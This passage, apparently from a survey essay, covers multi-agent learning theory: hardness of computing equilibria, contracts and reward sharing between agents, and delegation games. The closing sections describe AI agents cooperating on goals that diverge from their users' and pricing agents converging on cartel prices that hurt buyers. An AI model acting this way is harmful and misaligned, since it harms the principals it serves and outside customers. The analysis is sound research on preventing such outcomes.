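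This problem can be converted exactly into one with a single decision-maker, a method Garrido-Merchán credits to Dibangoye and others (2016). A planner does all its work before the robots start, without seeing their readings. It tracks the "occupancy state", the probability of every combination of hidden state and robot histories. For each step, it gives each robot a rule that assigns an action to every history. The current occupancy state and these rules fully determine the next occupancy state, so the planner faces a single-agent problem without randomness.

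The two robots from the first section face two corridors, one of them blocked, and each robot's sensor is correct 80 per cent of the time. The chance that the left corridor is open and both sensors are correct is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The chance that it is open and only one particular sensor is wrong is 0.08, and the chance that it is open and both are wrong is 0.02. The same figures apply to the right corridor, and the resulting eight numbers are the occupancy state. Each robot has four possible rules, such as "follow the sensor" or "always go left", so the planner compares 16 pairs. If splitting up carries a penalty of 2, the best pair is for both robots to follow their sensors, which gives an average reward of 5.36.

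Large problems are still hard. After ten readings there are 1,024 histories of that length, so the planner must choose among 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for each robot at that step alone. The planner also needs the exact probability of every state change and every sensor reading to update the occupancy state. Robots that learn by trial and error don't have these numbers. Garrido-Merchán therefore calls the reduction a planning tool, which becomes a learning method only under additional assumptions.

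Communication can remove much of the difficulty, because robots that broadcast every reading face the same problem as a central controller. The problem also drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if no agent affects another's state or observations and each sees its own state fully. An NP-complete problem is still hard, but this case closely resembles that of the drones, which plan one after another and efficiently achieve at least half of the best return. In such a case, a designer who accepts a fraction of the best welfare can have a guarantee that would otherwise be infeasible.

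### Equilibria that ignore the clock

When agents have different rewards, a designer may require only a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a two-player game with one state, linear programming finds the one with the highest welfare in polynomial time. With many states, the difficulty of finding it depends on what information the agents' policies can use.

The simplest kind of policy is stationary: it uses the same probabilities every time the agents are in the same state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with only two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed margin of error. This result applies to equilibria that must hold from every state. If they need to hold only on average over the starting states, the proof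 for a fixed margin of error also relies on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture.

When agents take turns, only one acts in each state. There are then no simultaneous actions to correlate, so every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

The problem becomes easy if policies can also depend on the time step. An algorithm can then start at the last step, where each state is a one-shot game, and find an equilibrium of each game. These equilibria give the value of reaching each state, which turns the previous step into a set of one-shot games too, and the algorithm repeats this back to the first step. It can't work backward like this for a stationary policy, because the value of each state depends on the policy and the policy depends on those values.

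With discounting, the algorithm can stop once later steps hardly matter. Daskalakis and colleagues use log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps for an error of ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is about 460 steps, so the agents need about 460 sets of action probabilities instead of one. The same paper gives an algorithm that learns such a policy without knowing the game. The number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of agents, whereas earlier methods needed exponentially many. The agents can run it without a central controller, but they need shared random numbers.

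Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when control doesn't alternate between agents. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) shows this for games with two agents and two actions each. Both agents act at once and affect the rewards, but only one, the controller, affects which state comes next. In these games, a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium.

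The proof turns a logic circuit into a game. Each variable in the circuit becomes a state in which the other agent earns 1 for matching the controller's action. The controller's incentives come from which state comes next, and the transitions are set so that the controller prefers the action that the logic gate prescribes. An equilibrium therefore assigns the variables values that satisfy every gate, and finding such values is PPAD-hard.

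Learning is still efficient in single-controller games if the agents may share a random seed at the start. Farina and colleagues point out that no-regret learning then produces a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the seed picks a stationary policy for each agent. In a warehouse, for example, a number drawn each morning could give robot A priority in every corridor all day. It remains hard to find an equilibrium like the traffic light, which makes a new random draw at every meeting and depends only on where the robots are. Games in which the controller's actions don't directly affect any rewards are also easy. The other agents can then settle on an equilibrium in each state separately, and the controller solves a single-agent problem given what they do.

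### Low regret in games with many states

Welfare bounds for smooth games apply to any agents with low regret. However, *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* shows that independent agents can't efficiently achieve low regret in every Markov game, assuming that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient algorithm. The result holds for two agents whose policies depend only on the current state and time step. With three agents, it also covers policies that depend on the whole history, assuming that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient randomized algorithm either.

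Even a single program that knows the whole game and picks every agent's policy fails if the agents draw their random numbers separately during each episode.

An agent can learn about its partner within an episode. Suppose each episode repeats a one-shot game H times, and the agents use T different joint policies over the course of training. An agent that deviates can watch its partner's first moves, work out which of the T policies the partner is using, and respond to it for the rest of the episode. This fails only if T is exponentially large in H, because then an episode is too short to tell the policies apart. If T is smaller, the agents can have low regret only if they are close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in some round, and finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

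If nobody knows the game in advance, then in some games with m agents, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in m before it can give every agent low regret. In one-shot games, a polynomial number is enough. The exponential lower bound holds without any assumption about computational complexity.

Agents can still find an equilibrium efficiently. In V-learning, they play independently and record what they did, then use shared random numbers to choose which parts of the record to replay. This replay is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the hardness result implies that their play during training does not have low regret in every game. A welfare bound that relies on low regret could therefore apply to the finished policy but not to what the agents earn while they learn.

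The hardness results rule out only polynomial time. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, proved in September 2026 that independent agents can achieve low regret in any discounted Markov game if they have more time. Their agents share no random numbers, send no messages and never see each other's policies. The regret bound covers deviations that depend on the whole history, and it holds under these conditions:

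- All agents run the same algorithm, which changes the policy more slowly for early steps of an episode than for late ones.
- After every episode, each agent learns the exact long-run value of each of its actions in every state.
- If agents see only the states, their own actions and their own costs, every state must instead come up with at least some minimum probability whenever all agents keep exploring.

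The slow changes at early steps keep the later part of the game stable. If early behaviour shifted quickly, the agents would keep reaching different states, and what they had learned about the later steps would be of little use.

After T episodes of H steps each, average regret shrinks in proportion to

$$T^{-3/(3H+1)}.$$

With ten steps, halving the regret takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. Discounting limits this increase because only a certain number of steps matter. For any fixed discount factor, the total time is quasi-polynomial in the accuracy, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that polynomial time is impossible if solving PPAD's path-following problem takes exponential time, an assumption known as "ETH for PPAD".

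The bound requires far more episodes than anyone could run in practice. Suppose two agents with two actions each play a game with γ = 0.9, where total costs can be at most 10, and want their regret to be at most 0.1. About 51 steps matter, and the formula gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰ episodes. Agents did much better than this bound in tests on four small games. The amount an agent could gain by deviating fell in all four, in runs of 1,000 episodes when agents knew the exact values and 500,000 when they had to estimate them.

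The theorem does not cover welfare. If the game is also smooth in its long-run returns, the two results together give independent learners a welfare guarantee. But designers can rarely check that condition, and running 10⁴⁰⁰ episodes is infeasible.

### Reaching a good equilibrium

In one-shot games, agents can reach *some* coarse correlated equilibrium quickly. Reaching a good one is another matter, as Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, proved for two-player games. They start from the fact that independent agents can correlate their actions only by changing their behaviour from round to round. Within round t, one agent draws its action from some distribution x⁽ᵗ⁾ and the other draws from y⁽ᵗ⁾, independently. After T rounds, the record of play is a mixture

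$$\mu=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha^{(t)}\,x^{(t)}\otimes y^{(t)},$$

where the weights α⁽ᵗ⁾ add up to 1 and ⊗ means that the two draws are independent. A distribution that can be written with T terms is T-sparse.

A 1-sparse coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and the best Nash equilibrium in the corridor has a welfare of 9.33. With two terms, the robots can copy the traffic light and reach 10.5. They could do so by repeating a cycle of four meetings. In three, A keeps to the side while B takes the middle with probability 1/3, and in the fourth, A takes the middle and B keeps to the side.

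If each player has n actions, n terms are always enough, because each action of the first player needs only one term to describe what the second player does. Linear programming finds the best equilibrium of this kind efficiently. But Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard when the number of terms, T, is noticeably smaller than n, for example n⁰·⁹⁹, and the allowed error in both welfare and regret shrinks like some power of 1/n. Learners with limited computing power therefore need roughly as many rounds as they have actions, even if they know the whole game and agree on a plan beforehand.

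The proof uses cliques. A clique in a network is a set of nodes that are all linked to each other, like a group of people who all know each other. It is NP-hard to find a clique that comes anywhere near the size of the largest one. Anagnostides and colleagues extend a 1989 construction by Gilboa and Zemel that turns a network into a game:

1. Each player names a node. If the two nodes are linked or identical, each player earns 1/2. If they name the same node, they also share a tiny bonus γ (not the discount factor here).
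2. Instead of naming a node, a player can try to guess the other's. A correct guess earns k/2 and costs the other player the same amount. A player who names any node much more often than one time in k is therefore worth guessing against, so both must spread their choices over at least about k nodes.
3. To earn the most, the players must nearly always name linked nodes, and the bonus draws them towards the same set of nodes. With T = 1, the best they can do is to spread evenly over a clique of size k.

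More rounds let the players collect the bonus more often. They can divide the k-node clique into T groups and use one group per round, so that they name the same node with probability T/k instead of 1/k. Their welfare is then 1 + γT/k. With a clique of four nodes, welfare is 1 + γ/4 with one round and 1 + γ/2 with two. Conversely, anyone who has a near-best equilibrium with T terms can use it to find a clique of size at least k/T. A fast algorithm for finding such equilibria would therefore also give a fast way to find a clique within a factor of about 2T of the largest, and finding such a clique is NP-hard unless T is close to n.

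If all T rounds count equally, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best such equilibrium's welfare, even 1 per cent. The same holds if welfare means the return of the worse-off player. The games in this proof always have an easily found equilibrium with almost no welfare, but they have a good one only if the network contains a large clique.

A thousand rounds may be manageable for two robots with a thousand actions each. The bound matters more if each "action" is a whole policy. If the robots from earlier, with about 60 million policies each, treated those policies as actions in a general one-shot game, the bound would be about 60 million rounds. This is only a rough guide, because games in which robots choose policies have structure that the proof doesn't account for.

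The result is also much weaker if designers accept a fixed margin of error. In that case, Anagnostides and colleagues rule out only guarantees that hold within a fixed number of rounds, under a separate assumption called the planted clique conjecture. They suspect that much stronger limits hold but have not proved them.

In two-player games with a shared signal, a central computer can efficiently find the equilibrium with the highest welfare and tell each player what to do. With many players, the full table of payoffs is usually too large to write down. When a shorter description replaces it, finding the highest-welfare equilibrium is typically NP-hard, even with a shared signal.

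### What hardness leaves open

All these theorems concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some games. So no efficient learning rule can be guaranteed to reach near-best welfare in every game, and more capable agents don't change this, because the theorems apply to any program. But the theorems don't rule out a guarantee for one particular warehouse or market, which is what a designer needs.

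A game's structure can make guarantees computationally tractable, as in potential games and smooth games, but a class that looks simple may still be hard, so each class needs its own proof. Single-controller games seemed likely to have an efficient algorithm. Farina and colleagues describe a natural approach that failed before they proved that stationary equilibria are hard to find in these games too.

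The theorems also have little bearing on small games, because they describe how the required computation grows with the size of the game. Planning for two robots with two sensor readings each is easy, and exact planning may be feasible for somewhat larger teams over a few steps.

Whether typical large games are easy is less clear. The hard games in these proofs encode circuits or networks, and we have no particular reason to expect a warehouse to resemble them. Yorulmaz and colleagues got good results in games where their own bound is extremely large, which suggests that many games are much easier than the worst case, though four small games are thin evidence. But games can be hard without being carefully designed. The planted clique conjecture is about random networks with a hidden clique, and if it is true, most games built from such networks are hard. Nobody has shown whether the games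 that AI agents actually play are more like these or the easy ones.

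## Can changing the rules of interaction supply the guarantee?

If no learning rule guarantees high welfare in every game, a designer may be able to change the game instead. The designer can alter the agents' rewards or let them sign binding agreements, so that each agent's selfish learning leads to a good joint outcome.

### A fine for defecting

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector pays t to the other agent. If both defect, the payments cancel.

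| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Defect** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 3 by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so cooperating is better when t is above 2. If the other agent defects, it earns t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when t is above 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant when t is above 2, meaning it is better whatever the other agent does. When both cooperate, neither pays anything.

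A smaller fine can fail to make both agents cooperate. With t = 1.5, defecting is still better against a cooperator, but cooperating is better against a defector. This turns the dilemma into a game of chicken. In each of its two deterministic equilibria, exactly one agent defects, so welfare is 5 instead of 6.

A large enough fine also leads learning agents to cooperate. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, the slope of an agent's return in its own probability of cooperating becomes t − 1 − q, which is always positive when the fine t is above 2. Agents that follow this slope end up cooperating from any starting point. No-regret learners do too, because each defection lowers an agent's return by at least t − 2. With t = 3, an agent whose regret averages 0.1 per round can defect in at most 10 per cent of rounds.

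### Contracts in games with many states

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, extend this idea to Markov games. They add a negotiation before the game starts:

1. One designated agent proposes a contract. It sets payments between the agents for every state and joint action, plus a one-off payment on signing. All payments sum to zero.
2. All agents vote on the contract. If anyone refuses, they play the original game.
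3. If everyone accepts, the payments are added to the agents' rewards. Agents can still take any action, but they can't avoid the payments.

According to the main theorem, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game has the highest achievable welfare. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own policy from any state, including states that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as an agent threatening to refuse paid work that it would want to do.

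The theorem requires that all agents observe the full state and that the allowed contracts include every payment rule with payments up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward per step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, contracts must allow payments as large as 100.

The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. Any other agent can refuse the contract and get what it would earn in the original game, so the proposer can keep at most the best total welfare minus what the others would earn by refusing. In the dilemma, that is 6 − 1 = 5. The proposer can get all 5 with a contract that prescribes the best joint policy, heavily fines any departure from it, and takes the other agent's gain of 2 as a signing payment. If the other agent refused because it gained nothing, the proposer could lower the signing payment slightly. A contract that led to lower welfare would leave less for the proposer,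 so the proposer chooses the best joint policy. The final split of 5 and 1 is still very unequal.

However, the claim holds for every subgame-perfect equilibrium only under a further assumption. In the formal model, all agents vote at once. If each expects another to refuse, none can change the result by accepting. Refusing every contract and then defecting is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, with a welfare of 2. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out the same kind of equilibrium in its own version of contracting. The problem disappears if agents vote one after another, or if they never refuse a contract that would benefit them.

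The theorem also depends on who may propose. Christoffersen and colleagues show that it can fail if two agents can propose at different times, because an agent may accept a bad outcome now in order to become the proposer later. Outcomes can also be inefficient without a vote, when players simply announce binding offers of payment before they act. Jackson and Wilkie studied this case and, according to *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), found games in which every resulting equilibrium is inefficient, although the original game had an efficient one. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) adds that this can happen even when the players know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to write.

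In general, whoever enforces a contract has to see every agent's action. If deviations are detectable, meaning that the next state always reveals whether someone departed from the best joint policy and who it was, the enforcer needs only the current and next state to set payments. For example, a robot that drives down the middle of a corridor can be identified from its position. But if a pallet blocks an aisle and any of three robots could have dropped it, the state doesn't show which one to fine.

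Detectability can also make contracts much shorter. With 10 states and 216 joint actions, a general contract needs 2,160 entries, while one based on pairs of states needs at most 100. But with 1,000 states, the general contract needs 216,000 entries and the state-pair contract up to a million, so the state-pair contract's only remaining benefit is that nobody has to observe actions.

### Training agents to use contracts

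Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with 2, 4 and 8 agents, with five training runs per setting. Each contract had a fixed form and a single adjustable number. In Cleanup, for example, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and the contract gives agents up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste they remove. In another game, an ambulance that loses 100 per step of delay can compensate slower cars, which lose only 1 per step, for letting it pass.

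The training method, MOCA, has two phases. The agents first play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each. They then keep this behaviour fixed and learn which contracts to propose and accept. The comparison methods were selfish training without contracts, a single learner that controls all agents ("joint training"), and gifting, in which agents can give each other reward at any step but can't commit to doing so. A selfish agent has no reason to give reward once its partner has cooperated, and gifting did no better than selfish training in the dilemma.

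Contracts achieved the best possible welfare in the dilemma with 2, 4 and 8 agents, but the larger versions are a weak test of cooperation. With eight agents, each gets 8 if all cooperate. If only some do, each defector gets 9 and the cooperators get nothing. Seven defectors and one cooperator therefore produce a total welfare of 63, nearly as much as the 64 from full cooperation.

In the second game, each agent decides how much to invest in a common fund. With eight agents, an investor gets back 0.15 of each unit, so a fine above 0.85 per unit withheld makes full investment the best choice. Contracts could set fines of up to 1.2, yet the agents earned less with MOCA than with joint training, especially when there were more of them. So even when a contract would make full investment each agent's best choice, the agents aren't guaranteed to learn to propose and accept it.

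In the three more complex games, MOCA matched or beat joint training in eight of nine settings. The exception was a two-agent apple harvest with so much space that selfish agents did best. These results are encouraging, but joint training falls short of the true optimum because a single learner has to search an enormous number of joint actions. The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, since it assumes a rich set of contracts and describes equilibria, not the result of training.

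### Sharing rewards

Agents can also change their incentives gradually, without a contract. Suppose each agent in the dilemma gives a share s of its reward to the other. A lone defector then keeps 5(1 − s) and its partner gets 5s, which has the same effect as fining the defector 5s. Cooperation becomes dominant once s exceeds 0.4.

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents learn how much to share. Each agent starts with 99 per cent of the weight on its own loss (they use losses instead of rewards). It keeps its current mix while its loss is falling and tries a different one when its loss rises. This rule comes from an upper bound on the price of anarchy, here the equilibrium loss divided by the lowest possible loss, so 1 is ideal. Computing it for the whole game is usually infeasible, so the agents estimate it only between their current joint policy and the next one. For a small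 learning step Δt, it is at most about

$$1+\Delta t\,\max_i\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i+\frac{\lVert\nabla_i f_i\rVert^2}{\mu f_i}\Big),$$

where fᵢ is agent i's loss after sharing, ∇ᵢfᵢ is its slope in the agent's own policy, and μ is a constant that the designer sets.

Gemp and colleagues prove this bound, up to an error of order Δt². But the bound approaches 1 in every game as the steps shrink, so a value near 1 gives no information about the equilibrium the agents are moving toward. The only property they guarantee outright is that sharing neither creates nor destroys reward.

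The improvements in welfare have been observed in experiments but not proved. In one test, four drivers each need 65 minutes to get to work. When a shortcut is added, all of them are tempted to take it, and selfish drivers then need 80 minutes. Drivers who learned to share losses averaged close to the original 65 minutes. In a game where two agents collect coins, total reward came close to the best possible, but the agents sometimes went back to defecting for a while.

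Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues point out in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* that sharing rewards has no effect in cooperative games where all agents have the same objective, because any weighted average of identical rewards is the same reward. Sharing therefore can't help two agents stuck at (b,b), where each earns 1 instead of a possible 2.

DRIVE, a newer scheme introduced in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the payments automatically. An agent that did at least as well as expected announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the announced reward, and both agents adjust their rewards accordingly. In the dilemma, this can swap the payoffs of 5 and 0, so the defector gets nothing.

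Altmann and colleagues prove that the swap makes cooperation dominant, even if all rewards are rescaled, but they state that this doesn't guarantee that learning converges. The swap also assumes that the victim's average has already fallen to 0. A defector's adjusted reward equals its partner's average, which is still 2.98 after 149 rounds of mutual cooperation and one betrayal, so a single defection lowers the defector's reward by only 0.02. In tests with up to 12 agents, DRIVE nevertheless kept cooperation high while rewards changed, and most rival schemes with fixed or learned payments deteriorated.

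### Paying from outside

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, adds a planner that rewards and punishes the agents after seeing their actions. The planner predicts how each reward or punishment will change the agents' next learning step and adjusts it to raise welfare. Two agents that initially cooperated a quarter of the time played 4,000 episodes of three games. The table shows how often both cooperated at the end, averaged over ten runs.

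| Game | No planner | With planner | 4,000 episodes after the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt because it is an equilibrium of that game even without payments. In the dilemma, the planner had to stay to sustain cooperation, although its payments shrank over time. The planner first rewarded cooperation and later relied on punishing defection, which cost little once defection was rare.

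Baumann does not prove convergence, and the results depend on accurate information about the agents. The planner in the table was given the agents' exact expected returns and how their policies would change. When it had to estimate these from play, mutual cooperation in the dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent. In a more complex coin-collecting game, results varied widely between five runs, and in one of them an agent ended up worse off than if both had grabbed every coin.

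Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) prove in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* that payments can guide learners. They assume only that every agent has low regret once payments are included. The payer picks an equilibrium, gives a small bonus for playing it, and compensates any agent that plays its part while others don't. For the two agents stuck at (*b*,*b*), if the payer promises 1.1 to anyone who plays *a* while the other plays *b*, then *a* is dominant, and the payer owes nothing once both play *a*.

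In games with a single state, the average payment and the distance from the chosen equilibrium both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. This answers, at least for these games, the objection that theorems about equilibria don't show how learners behave. Convergence can be slow. For two agents with rewards between 0 and 1 and regret of at most √T after T rounds, the bound guarantees an average payment below 0.1 only after about ten million rounds. The payer's total budget also has to keep growing, because no fixed budget is enough for every set of no-regret learners. The method extends to games with several moves, but if the payer sees only the moves made, the largest payment per round may have to grow as well.

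The payments shrink to zero over time only if the chosen outcome is already an equilibrium. In the dilemma, a payer that can't impose fines would have to give each agent at least 2 in every round to stop it from defecting. That costs at least 4 per round to raise welfare by 4, from 2 to 6. A contract in which the agents agree to fines for defecting achieves the same gain at no cost, because the fines are never paid.

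### Language models that write contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared several such rules using six language-model agents, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The models played four social dilemmas in every combination and were told to maximise their own points. In the contract version, each model proposed a contract and the group voted for one, which took effect only if every model accepted it. In the mediator version, models could choose to let a mediator play for them, following a plan announced in advance.

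Welfare in the table is scaled so that it is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column shows a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Rule | All models equally common | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' full background | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with partners' own record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
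| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome under every rule in the table except "none". Yet welfare under these rules ranged from 0.23 to 0.80, so proving that a good equilibrium exists is a poor guide to what agents will do. The contracts did better partly because many of them made cooperation dominant or nearly so. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts ensured that an agent could never do better by defecting.

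### Enforcement, honesty and what a payment means

All these guarantees assume that the payments are made. That is easy when one company trains all the agents, since it can change their reward functions. Agents with different owners need a party they trust, such as someone who holds a deposit of 3 from each and pays out the fines. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, a mediator could play this role by collecting the players' commitments and enforcing the transfers. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues that contracts about rewards are easier to enforce than contracts that dictate actions. Such contracts help only if the enforcer can verify the events that trigger payment.

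Reward sharing can fail even when everyone reports honestly. An agent trained on the average of both rewards will cooperate with a constant defector, because that average is 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. A partner that secretly ignores the arrangement therefore earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. DRIVE has a similar weakness, because a neighbour can impose an undeserved penalty by sending a false reply. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this, but also show that defectors still face penalties as long as each has an honest neighbour.

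Private information causes a deeper problem. Suppose cleaning the river is worth 5 to agent B and costs agent A either 1 or 4, with equal odds, and only A knows which. If B offers slightly more than 4, A always accepts, and B gains about 1. If B offers slightly more than 1, A accepts half the time, and B gains about 2 on average. B therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the river stays dirty although cleaning it was worthwhile. Average welfare is 2 instead of 2.5. B can't learn the cost by asking, because A would always claim that it is 4.

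Gemp and colleagues cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that no set of rules can always maximize welfare, balance its budget, attract voluntary participants and make honesty worthwhile. The contract theorem avoids this result by assuming that all agents know each other's rewards. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) makes the same point about side payments and designs a bargaining procedure for players with private payoffs. Designers of such procedures have to give up at least one of the four properties, and they often give up some welfare.

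Finally, a payment has to affect what an AI system does. During reinforcement learning, it does so by definition. A deployed language model usually no longer learns from rewards, so points affect its behavior only if its instructions or earlier training make it pursue them. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to pursue points, and the models' written reasoning mostly cited their own gain. This shows that models can respond sensibly to contracts, but not that a fine would change their behavior when their instructions don't mention one.

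One reply is to charge the owners instead, in money or computing time, and leave it to them to give their agents matching goals. The guarantee then depends on whether each owner does this accurately and whether a unit of payment is worth about the same to everyone. Tewolde and colleagues caution that value often can't be transferred in this way.

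## Does high welfare among the agents mean high welfare for people?

Every welfare guarantee so far concerns the sum of the rewards written into the game. That sum can be high while people do badly. An agent's reward may differ from what its user wants, the agents may gain at the expense of people outside the game, or a few users may get nearly all of the total.

### Agents that cooperate on the wrong goal

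*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what happens when several people, the principals, each leave their decisions to an AI agent. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same joint actions, one for the agents and one for the principals. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a road along the beach. If the cars take different roads, the one on the autobahn earns 6 and the one by the beach earns 2. If they take the same road, each earns 3 on the autobahn or 0 by the beach. Suppose, unlike in the paper, that the two passengers are friends who want to drive along the beach together.

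| Roads taken | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both autobahn | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| One on each | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Both beach | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so selfish cars both take it. Cars that cooperate perfectly take different routes, which raises their total welfare from 6 to 8 but lowers the passengers' total from 2 to 0. The passengers do best in the outcome where the cars get no reward.

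Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that can go wrong, and measure each on a scale where 1 is best:

- **Individual alignment** is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to its best response to the others, compared with its worst.
- **Collective alignment** is how similar the agents' preferences are to those of the group as a whole.
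- **Collective capability** is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable welfare the agents close by cooperating.

To compare preferences, they shift and rescale every payoff function, so that multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten makes no difference. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the agent's rescaled function and its principal's. With the distance measure they use in their experiments, each car's alignment with its passenger is only about 0.06.

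Even if each agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its own principal, the outcome can be bad, because in a prisoner's dilemma both agents will defect. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can deprive the principals of almost everything they could have gained.

Almost perfect collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one gives 2 points to the other. The players agree almost completely about which outcomes are good, but each wants to name slightly less than the other, and in the only equilibrium both name 2.

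Agents can be perfectly aligned with their principals and cooperate perfectly, yet still fail to maximise their principals' total welfare. Suppose a free charging point is worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Bob. Each has an agent that wants its owner to get it. Ann's agent also values this at 10, but Bob's agent values it at 20. The measure of individual alignment ignores scale, so both agents get a perfect score of 1. If the agents maximise their own total, they give the charging point to Bob, and the people's total is 2 instead of 10. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in such cases the outcome is only Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would help one principal without hurting another. The agents are sure to maximise the principals' welfare only if the ratio of the agent's scale to its principal's is the same for every pair.

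Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below its maximum:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-\mathrm{IA}_i)+r\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-\mathrm{CC})(w_\star-w_0)\big]+R.$$

The first term is the loss from misalignment. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K depends on the distance measure. The bracket is the welfare the agents themselves lose. In it, w⋆ is the highest welfare they could achieve, w₀ is their welfare at the worst equilibrium, w_ε is the lowest welfare they could get if they also make mistakes, and CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals', and R accounts for unequal scales. Collective alignment limits a separate gap, between the best achievable welfare and an ideal in which everyone gets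 their favourite outcome at once.

The bound is informative only when alignment is high. For the two passengers, the first term alone is about 15, but their average welfare can only range from 0 to 5. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, each car would need an alignment of at least 0.94, even if the cars made no mistakes and cooperated perfectly.

In experiments on small random games, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in games with only about ten outcomes. The bounds became looser in larger games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from a sample of outcomes, because estimating capability requires seeing how the agents perform both alone and together. The theory covers one-shot games with one agent per person and has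 not yet been extended to Markov games.

The stated goals may also be wrong because a principal can profit from giving its own agent a false goal. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that the most a principal can gain by lying is the difference between what the agent achieves when told the truth and what it would achieve by taking the best action that any instruction could make it take. If principals lie, the sum of the agents' rewards no longer measures what the principals want, even if every agent follows its instructions exactly.

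### When outsiders pay

Agents that serve their users perfectly may still harm other people. The bank customers in Shen and colleagues' experiment were not players in the game, and neither are the customers of shops that let AI agents set their prices. If only the sellers are players, the joint policy with the highest social welfare is for all of them to charge the monopoly price.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a standard model market in which four sellers with a unit cost of 1 offer similar products, and buyers can also buy nothing. The table adds the buyers' surplus, calculated from the same demand formula. This surplus is how much more their purchases are worth to them than they pay.

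| | Competitive equilibrium | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Sellers' total profit | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Sellers and buyers together | 1.35 | 1.16 |

Moving to the monopoly price more than doubles the sellers' welfare, but the buyers lose more than the sellers gain. Proving that the sellers' learning reaches the global optimum would therefore prove that buyers will pay cartel prices. Binding contracts like those described in the previous section would help the sellers reach that optimum.

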